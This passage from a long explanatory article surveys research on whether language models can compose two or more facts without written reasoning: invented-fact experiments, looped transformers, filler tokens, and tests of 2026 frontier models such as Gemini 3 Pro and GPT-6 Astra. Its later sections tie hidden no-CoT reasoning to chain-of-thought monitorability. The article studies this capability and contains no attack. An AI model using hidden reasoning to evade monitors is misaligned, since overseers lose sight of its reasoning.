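This could explain the success with Scala. The invented fact about Hassan-Virtanen was the first hop, where an isolated fact can work. The second hop was a real fact that Llama may have learned to use during its original training, for example from texts that mention the creator of a company's main programming language. Nobody has counted such texts for the facts in the study. A direct test would put the invented fact in the second hop, by teaching a model an invented fact about Scala and asking about a real company that uses the language. If the explanation is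 right, the model should fail.

In *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, Johnston and Belrose (2025) found a stricter requirement with invented facts. Their models needed practice using both the first fact as a first hop and the second fact as a second hop. Learning to compose facts also took about twice as much of a model's storage capacity as learning the facts alone, which fits the idea that the model stores two copies of them.

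Ye and colleagues also show that finding the bridge entity in a model's hidden states is weak evidence that the model can compose facts. During the memorization stage, the logit lens recovered the bridge entity in 92.1% of cases with composed facts, although the model could not yet answer new two-hop questions.

In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small models on chains of two to four hops. The amount of training data the models needed grew exponentially with the number of hops, and the number of layers they needed grew linearly. Training on short chains first reduced the amount of data needed but did not remove the problem.

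### A hundred thousand invented people

The experiments so far with models trained from scratch used symbols instead of sentences, but in June 2026 Karmim and colleagues tested the same idea with ordinary language. They invented 100,000 people, each with a birthday, a birth city, a university, a major, an employer, a city of work, one friend and one enemy. A small GPT-2 model learned each person's biography in five wordings.

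The researchers divided the people into two groups with no friendships or enmities between them. The training text included single-fact biographies of everyone, but only the exposed group also appeared in sentences that joined facts. Some of these sentences named the bridge ("explicit"), and others left it out ("implicit"), such as one saying when Zinedine's closest friend was born.

After this training, the researchers fine-tuned the model on questions about 75% of the exposed people and tested it on the other 25% and on the unexposed group. They tried nine combinations of ordinary sentences and database-style triples. The table shows the accuracy of direct answers to two-hop questions for some of these combinations.

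| Extra training text about exposed people | Exposed people | Unexposed people |
|---|---|---|
| single facts as triples | 1% | 1% |
| explicit sentences | 2% | 2% |
| implicit sentences | 54% | 1% |
| implicit triples | 71% | 1% |
| explicit and implicit, sentences and triples | 76% | 1% |

Missing knowledge does not explain the scores in the right-hand column. The model correctly answered 97% of single-hop questions about unexposed people in the first row and 82% in the last. If its errors were independent, it knew both facts for about two-thirds of the pairs in the last row, but it composed almost none of them. A Llama-style model of similar size showed the same pattern, with a best score of 78% for exposed people.

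The 76% may not reflect composition either. An implicit sentence states the joined fact, so the model could memorize when Zinedine's friend was born without using the friend's identity. Explicit sentences failed on their own, which fits this explanation, because they name the friend right before the birthday and the model doesn't need to connect the birthday to Zinedine. Karmim and colleagues suggest that the extra text taught associations about particular people, not a general way to combine facts. None of the models could answer three-hop questions, which a general method might have made possible.

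Making the joined facts more common also lowered single-hop accuracy for unexposed people. With implicit triples, it fell to 40%, probably because the extra text left less room for their biographies in each batch of training data.

### What the upper layers learn

In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues investigated why models fail on questions whose second hop is an isolated fact. They trained an eight-layer model on the same kind of invented world as Wang and colleagues. Like Ye and colleagues, they found that the model learned to answer questions with a composed second fact but stayed near 0% accuracy on those with an isolated one.

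By layer 5, the model had usually found the bridge. To test whether it had one stable representation of each entity, the researchers replaced the bridge's hidden state with one for the same entity from a different fact. In the song example, this would mean replacing the state for "the performer of Imagine" with the state for "the husband of Yoko Ono", both of which refer to John Lennon. Early in training, the swap ruined the answer. It later stopped doing so, first for states from composed facts and then for states from isolated ones. As each change happened, the model also got better at questions that began with that kind of fact.

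The first hop therefore works, and the problem is in layers 6 to 8. When a model answers the single question "Who is John Lennon's spouse?", the lower layers find Yoko Ono, and the upper layers only have to turn the result into a word. In a two-hop question, the lower layers find Lennon, so the upper layers have to look up his spouse. They learn to do this for facts that appear as second hops in training, but not for facts that appear only in isolation.

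Zhang and colleagues checked this in two ways:

- They tried to predict the final hidden state from the one at layer 5 with a simple linear formula. It worked almost perfectly for single facts but noticeably less well for two-hop questions, which suggests that the upper layers do more work there.
- They stopped layers 6 to 8 from reading earlier positions in the text. Single-fact answers hardly changed, while accuracy on two-hop questions fell almost to zero.

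They then trained the upper layers to look up the isolated facts, feeding the trained model's own hidden states for entities and relations into layer 6. This training included no two-hop questions about those facts, yet the model became much better at using them as second hops. This is the strongest evidence for the explanation, because the only change was to give the upper layers the training they were thought to lack.

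It may also explain why putting the second facts in later layers did not help Balesni and colleagues. Those layers learned about Hay from texts that named her, and the model's internal result for "Russ's spouse" may not match the representation her name produces, as Shi also argued.

### Using the same layers twice

A looped model does not need a second copy. In Zhang and colleagues' version, the lower four layers and the upper four share weights, so the input passes through the same four layers twice before the model answers. A fact the model can look up in the first pass is then also available in the second, provided the first pass outputs the bridge in a form the layers can use as input.

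Training appears to produce such a form. The researchers compared two hidden states of the bridge entity, one after the first layer of the second round and one after the first layer when the model reads the entity's name. On a scale where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, their similarity was 0.81 in the looped model and about 0 in the ordinary one.

The next table gives accuracy on two-hop questions. The real facts come from Wikidata, and the models learned them from scratch.

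| First fact → second fact | Ordinary model, invented facts | Looped GPT, invented facts | Looped Llama, invented facts | Looped GPT, real facts | Looped Llama, real facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| composed → composed | about 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| isolated → composed | over 80% | 97% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| composed → isolated | about 0% | 97% | 83% | 79% | 74% |
| isolated → isolated | about 0% | 84% | 54% | 66% | 62% |

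Sharing layers helps, but how much depends on the setup. In an appendix to the study, models with shared layers reached only about 60% on two isolated facts, and a looped model with four layers in total reached about 10%. Deeper models did better. Zhang and colleagues also cite a study in which models trained on written intermediate steps reached nearly 100% on two isolated facts, but someone has to supply those steps.

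Wang and colleagues had already shared weights between the lower and upper halves of their model in 2024. They found that it eventually learned to compose isolated facts, though much more slowly than it learned to combine composed ones.

In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) ruled out the extra computation alone as the cause. A four-layer model that ran once and an ordinary eight-layer model both failed on isolated facts. The four-layer model succeeded when its layers ran twice, which took the same amount of computation as the eight-layer model. Running the layers four times cut the training needed from about 7,000 passes through the data to 2,000.

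Their looped models could also follow longer chains than any they were trained on when the researchers ran them for more rounds at test time. But too many rounds made the answers worse, which the researchers call overthinking, and this limits how long the chains can get.

Kohli and colleagues cite earlier work on models trained on ordinary text, in which looped models were better at reasoning than non-looped models of the same depth but worse at memorizing. This is expected, since a model that uses four layers twice has fewer weights in which to store facts than one with eight separate layers.

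The real facts in the table are also unusually well connected. Zhang and colleagues selected a dense part of Wikidata to get 7.2 two-hop examples per composed fact, because they read earlier results as showing that generalization needs a ratio above about 5.4. They cite a ratio of about 0.5 for the question set 2WikiMultiHopQA. The results therefore don't show that looping would help a model trained on text where joined facts are rare.

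### Invented facts in the prompt

When the prompt states both facts, a model doesn't have to retrieve anything from its weights, and its attention layers can read either fact at any depth. A failure therefore cannot result from facts being stored in the wrong layers. Many models still failed such a test in *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025).

Allen-Zhu trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters from scratch on 1 to 2 trillion tokens of web text. Some were standard transformers, and others replaced attention with a fixed-size memory. The test prompt listed three people's birth years, then matched each of three more people to someone in the first group with the same birth year. The model had to give the birth year of someone in the second group. The names and years were random, and the prompt was only about 100 tokens long.

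Guessing among the three years gives the right answer 33.3% of the time, and nearly every model scored within five points of that. Only the transformers with 8 billion parameters did better, at about 50%. If they guessed whenever they failed to follow the link, they followed it in about a quarter of cases, since 25% + 75% × ⅓ = 50%. Most of their advantage disappeared when the prompt contained 500 tokens of unrelated text.

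The models could read the prompt well enough. When the prompt stated the birth years of five people and asked for one of them, all models scored at least 99%. Other wordings and other kinds of facts, such as facts about cities, did not change the two-hop result.

This test differs in several ways from the one in which Llama 3 8B succeeded with couples and cities in the prompt, so the two results may not contradict each other.

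| | Allen-Zhu | Balesni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training before the test | 1 to 2 trillion tokens of web text | Llama's full training, including training to follow instructions |
| Solved examples in the prompt | none | 20 in the study's standard tests |
| Allowed answers | anything the model writes | only valid answers |
| Standard for success | reliably better than guessing | better than zero |

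Llama was also trained for much longer. According to Allen-Zhu, the closely related Llama 3.1 8B was trained on about 15 times as many tokens as the 8-billion-parameter models in the study. The standards for success differ too. A score of 50% where guessing gives 33% would count as some ability to compose under the looser standard, but as unreliable under the stricter one. The two results are compatible if the ability develops slowly during training and an 8-billion-parameter model has only begun to develop it after a trillion tokens.

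Allen-Zhu reports earlier experiments in which a transformer with fewer than 100 million parameters quickly became almost perfect at following chains in its prompt because its training included such chains throughout, so size is not the main limit. Allen-Zhu therefore recommends adding simple two-hop examples early in training instead of later. Larger recent models have also learned to follow chains in a prompt, since the three that Detkov and colleagues tested composed every two-hop chain they were given that way.

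### How far the results apply to frontier models

The small models' weakness comes from a design they share with most large ones, which is the main reason to take their results seriously. Ordinary transformers of any size have separate weights in every layer, so a fact stored in the lower layers is not automatically available in the upper ones. The failure with two invented facts also appeared in every model that Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned, from Qwen 2.5 7B to GPT-4o. The GPT-4o result is less certain, because GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o mini even when it wrote out the steps. The researchers suspect that GPT-4o learned the facts less well through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

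The comparison with frontier models is weakest in how the models are trained. Zhang and colleagues' ordinary model went through its data about 46,000 times, judging by the batch size and number of steps they report. A frontier model is trained on most of its text only a few times, but that text repeats famous facts in many wordings and combinations. France, for example, is the bridge between many people and many facts, while each bridge in Balesni and colleagues' data appears in only two facts. Frontier models also have many more layers, so they have more places to store an extra copy of a fact.

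Ratios measured in small models may not carry over to larger ones either. Zhang and colleagues suggest that generalization requires more than five joined facts for each single fact. If so, ordinary text would rarely contain enough joined facts, yet Llama composed about a third of the pairs it knew when the second fact was real. Wang and colleagues tested one unrealistic feature, the use of a single token for each name, and found that two-token names slowed learning but didn't change the final result.

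So the experiments are weak evidence about how often a frontier model composes famous facts. They are more informative about facts that a model has rarely had to use as a second step, which probably include obscure facts and those learned through fine-tuning. If a hospital fine-tunes a model on its staff list and phone directory, the model may correctly name the head of a ward and give that doctor's extension in separate questions, but still get the extension wrong when asked to reply with only the ward head's number. Putting both lists in the prompt, or letting the model write the doctor's name first, would be safer than further fine-tuning on each list separately.

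## Newer models and longer chains

When they had to answer directly, the best models of 2024 composed fewer than one in ten of the pairs they knew on SOCRATES. In January 2026, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt published results for newer models on chains of two, three and four real facts. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-hop questions correctly. The bridge in many of these questions is a number, and years had been the hardest bridges on SOCRATES.

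### Chains that run through numbers

Most of Greenblatt's chains start with a question whose answer is a whole number, such as an element's atomic number, the age at which a famous person died, or how many representatives a US state has. The next question uses that number to identify an element by its atomic number, a state by the order in which it joined the Union, or the person who won an award in the year 1900 plus the number. Longer chains continue from a state to its motto, flower or number of counties, or from an award winner to their date of birth.

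One three-hop question asks for the motto of a state whose place in the order of joining equals the atomic number of selenium:

| Hop | Look-up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | atomic number of selenium | 34 |
| 2 | 34th state to join the Union | Kansas |
| 3 | motto of Kansas | "Ad astra per aspera" |

The model has to reply with the motto alone. Gemini 3 Pro answered this question correctly but failed the same question about rhodium and cadmium, where the answers are the mottos of Utah and Arizona, respectively.

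Selenium has no connection to Kansas, so few documents are likely to suggest the answer. Greenblatt used unrelated facts like these to prevent shortcuts, whereas Yang and colleagues searched training text. He also left out descriptions that work almost like names. Writers so often introduce Andrew Johnson as the 17th US president that a model may treat the phrase as another name for him, which would remove a hop. Finally, he chose templates with many possible answers, so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%.

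| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |

On three-hop questions, GPT-4 scored no better than guessing could, and Opus 4 scored only slightly better. On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance. Gemini's accuracy fell by slightly less than half from two hops to three. The same proportional drop again would have left it at about 19%, so the fourth hop seems to have reduced its accuracy by a larger proportion than the third did. The longer questions use a different mix of templates, though, which could account for part of this.

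Progress from one model to the next was not steady either, as Anthropic's Opus 4.5 did worse than the older Opus 4. Scores also depended heavily on the choice of facts. On a narrower set of two-hop questions that Greenblatt built from facts he expected to be more familiar, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini's fell from 60% to 53%. With so few templates, neither model's score is a good estimate of how often it can combine two facts in general.

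### From accuracy to a compositionality gap

The percentages above are shares of all questions, including any for which a model lacked one of the facts. Greenblatt checked the single hops only for Opus 4.5, which answered 99.7% of them correctly, so its compositionality gap is almost the same as the share of two-hop questions it got wrong.

For the other models, we can only calculate limits. If Gemini 3 Pro could recall both facts for every two-hop question and reached all its correct answers by composing them, its gap was 40%. If it could recall both facts for only 95% of the questions, the gap was 37%, because the 60% it answered correctly is about 63% of that 95%.

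Missing knowledge is a poor explanation for GPT-4's low score. If Gemini knew both facts for every question, it composed them 60% of the time. At that rate, GPT-4's score of 9.7% would mean that it knew both facts for only about 16% of the questions. That is hard to believe, because so many of the facts are atomic numbers and the ages of famous people. The improvement since GPT-4 is therefore probably mostly in composition.

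The questions also seem sound, since Opus 4.5 answered 96.8% of them correctly when it could reason in writing. Its difficulty was combining facts from memory. In another test, Greenblatt added tables to the prompt listing every possible result of each hop, and repeated both the problem and the tables. Opus 4.5 then correctly answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions and more than three-quarters of the four-hop ones without writing any steps.

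Gemini 3 Pro's scores are less certain than the other models' because its reasoning can't be turned off. Greenblatt wrote the beginning of its reply, showed it 20 solved examples, and marked any response that included reasoning as wrong. The service he used to access the model may have failed to return some of the reasoning, which would make the scores too high. He put the chance of a large error from this at slightly under 10%. Gemini's failure on four-hop questions is evidence against such an error, since a model that was writing out the steps should have solved many of them. The unusual format could also have lowered Gemini's scores.

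### Filler tokens and repeated questions

Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4 reached the scores in the table with the help of filler tokens, which are tokens with no useful content placed between the question and the answer. Greenblatt used the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler.

| Model and chain length | Without filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, two hops | 46% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, three hops | 18% | 34% |
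| Opus 4, two hops | 17% | 31% |
| Opus 4, three hops | 5% | 7% |

Repeating the question several times worked about as well as filler.

Older models did not benefit from filler tokens. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) cite tests in which Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did equally well with and without filler, but they warn against assuming that larger models would not benefit either. The first sign that they were right came from mathematics. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) reports that filler raised Opus 4.5's score on competition problems from 45% to 51%.

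Filler more likely helps because of the extra tokens themselves than because it changes the prompt, for example by suggesting that the question is difficult. Greenblatt tested this on the mathematics problems. Opus 4.5 still scored 50.4% when he removed the text that explained the filler, and 51.1% when he told the model that the numbers were distractors, so the explanation made little difference.

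### What extra positions add to a forward pass

Filler tokens give a model more positions to compute at, but no more layers. Each one passes through every layer, where attention can read the question and any earlier filler. Writing out "Kansas" can carry a result from a late layer back to an earlier one, where the motto might be stored, but filler cannot. Filler should therefore let a model do more computation in parallel, but not a longer series of dependent steps.

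Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, studied what happens at these positions inside two large models with public weights, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One of their tasks is a two-hop question that ends with a spelling step, such as finding the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana. Another gives a chain of equations in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to recall any facts. The table shows accuracy with and without filler.

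| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| last letter of a city or element described in the question | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| sum of two recalled facts | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| chain of equations in the prompt | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Dots, numbers and letters of the alphabet all helped about equally, but scrambled sequences helped less. Filler placed before the question did not help at all. We would expect this if the model works on the question at the filler positions, since the computation at a token cannot use later text.

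The attention patterns are also consistent with this. Without filler, the position where DeepSeek V3 produces its answer directed up to 16% of its attention to the question. With filler, this fell to 3 or 4% in the same layer, and 13 to 18% went to the filler, which itself attended to the question.

Brauer and colleagues also used the logit lens to trace sums of two numerical facts. The first number appeared at early filler positions, the second at later ones, and the total in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers were usually present but the total was missing. In those cases the model had recalled the facts but failed to combine them, which is the kind of failure the compositionality gap measures.

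To test whether the model uses the information at these positions, the researchers paired questions that added the same number to different facts. They copied only the stored results for the filler tokens from the first question into the second. With 100 dots, the first question's answer typically rose from 96th to 11th place among the possible next tokens. It became the model's answer in only 13% of cases, but the filler positions clearly carry information about the particular question.

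On the equations, the intermediate values appeared across the layers in the same order with or without filler, but filler spread them over more positions. When the model wrote out its steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. This comparison covers only one task and one model, but it supports the view that filler spreads the usual computation over more positions without adding sequential steps. Filler may help with chains because several positions can retrieve the first fact at once, which would make the bridge clearer or available in an earlier layer. Nobody has yet tested this on questions like Greenblatt's.

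An answer after filler still counts as direct answering if the tester supplies the filler, because the model reads the question and the filler in one forward pass and the first token it produces has to begin the answer. Greenblatt also counts this as direct answering. It is less clear whether the term applies when the model writes the filler, as Kimi K2.5 did in one experiment, because each token then takes a separate forward pass. A model might store a result in filler it chooses freely, but it can't do so if it has to count from 1 to 25.

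Gemini's 46% is the better figure to compare with older tests, because Yang and colleagues did not use filler on SOCRATES. The two sets contain different questions, though, so the difference between 46% and GPT-4o's 7.6% is only a rough measure of progress.

### A forecast from 2023

In January 2023, the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would keep struggling to combine facts without a chain of thought. He turned the prediction into two questions on Manifold, a website where people bet on future events. The first was whether, by 2026, a model could add the atomic number of uranium to the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died (92 + 76 = 168). The second was whether a model could name the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube (76 + 6 = 82, which is lead).

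Greenblatt asked the models each question many times. Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 answered the first question correctly in all 128 attempts. On the second, Gemini was right 80% of the time with filler and 20% without it, while Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 failed every time. He concluded that the forecast was wrong on both counts.

The case is much stronger for the first question. The original terms required a model's most likely response, without random variation, but Gemini always started to reason under that setting, so Greenblatt had to allow a little randomness to get direct answers. He also thought the terms probably did not permit solved examples, which he normally needed to keep Gemini from reasoning, but he found a way to get correct answers to the second question without such examples.

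The two questions also test different abilities. Only the second is a chain, because the model needs the total before it can look up the element. In the first, the model can look up uranium and Euler in either order or at the same time. Greenblatt wrote larger sets of both kinds of question, with filler for Gemini and repeated questions for Opus 4.5.

| Task | Gemini 3 Pro | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
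| add two facts | 89.0% | 85.7% |
| add two facts, then name the element with that number | 36.0% | 7.3% |

The last look-up is easy by itself, yet adding it cut each model's correct answers by more than half. If the models could find the total equally often in both sets, Gemini completed the chain in about 40% of the cases where it found the total, and Opus 4.5 in about 9%. These shares are approximate because the second set leaves out atomic numbers as starting facts. Gao's forecast was therefore wrong for sums, but still close to correct for Opus 4.5 on chains.

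Models were also better at adding up several numerical facts than at following a chain with the same number of hops. With six facts, Gemini's answer was within 10 of the correct total about 75% of the time, although half of the totals were 288 or more.

### Models of late 2026

Models have kept getting better at answering without written reasoning, both on chains of facts and on other tasks. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) covers 43 sets of tasks. For each model, it estimates how long people need for tasks that the model gets right half the time without a chain of thought. That time doubled about once a year, with a 95% confidence interval for the doubling time of roughly six months to two years. Because the tasks come from many fields, the trend includes improvements in knowledge and guessing as well as in composition.

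Part of the improvement goes along with lower perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability of each actual next token)

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gives every actual next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. At OpenAI, Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models reason better without a chain of thought if they had a lower perplexity after their first stage of training, and that some changes to a model's architecture also helped. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (December 5, 2026) collected further evidence of a strong correlation between perplexity and this kind of reasoning. However, a model that predicts text better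 usually knows more facts, so it would answer more two-hop questions even if its compositionality gap stayed the same.

The clearest sign of progress on long chains comes from GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. An informal test compared it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 questions, most of them newly written, and Astra did at least as well on every one. Four of the questions differ in how many steps they take to reach Belgrade, but then continue in the same way. The model has to work out which inventor the city's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname, and name the element with that atomic number.

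| Starting point | Steps | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| last national capital down the Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| the same, but the river is the longest one through Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| the same, but Ulm is Einstein's birthplace | 6 | 20% | 0% |

Astra's scores fall as the chain gets longer, which suggests that the early steps matter. A model might guess the right airport without finding Belgrade, since few airports are named after inventors, but it would then do about equally well on all four questions, because they have the same answer. Each percentage comes from asking one question 20 or 50 times, so it shows how reliably Astra answers that question but not how it would do on other chains of the same length. OpenAI's system reported that neither model used any reasoning tokens.

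Astra may also differ from earlier models in its design. Shortly before the release, the technology news site The Information reported that Astra is a looped transformer, like some of the small models trained on invented facts. draganover cites this report, and Raschka (2026) treats the design as a rumor in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*. If the report is right, a fact stored in Astra's early layers could still be available for the second hop.

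According to *万字详解GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an article from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded to the report by saying that the computation in current frontier models, including Astra, is less than twice as deep as in GPT-4. Looping could still help with two-hop questions, because in experiments by Kohli and colleagues it helped even when the total depth stayed the same.

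Still, looping may contribute less to Astra's results than those experiments suggest. Most small-model studies train a model to predict only the answer to each question, whereas language models learn to predict every token. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, built a set of invented facts to study training on every token. A looped model and an ordinary one both answered almost none of the two-hop questions whose bridge had never appeared in a two-hop training example. They then designed looped models that pass the bridge to the second round in the same form it takes when the model reads the bridge's name. Two of the three versions answered these questions almost perfectly after training on answers alone. When such a model was trained to predict every token, its accuracy rose at first and then declined. It could still recall both facts, but it had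 become worse at the second hop.
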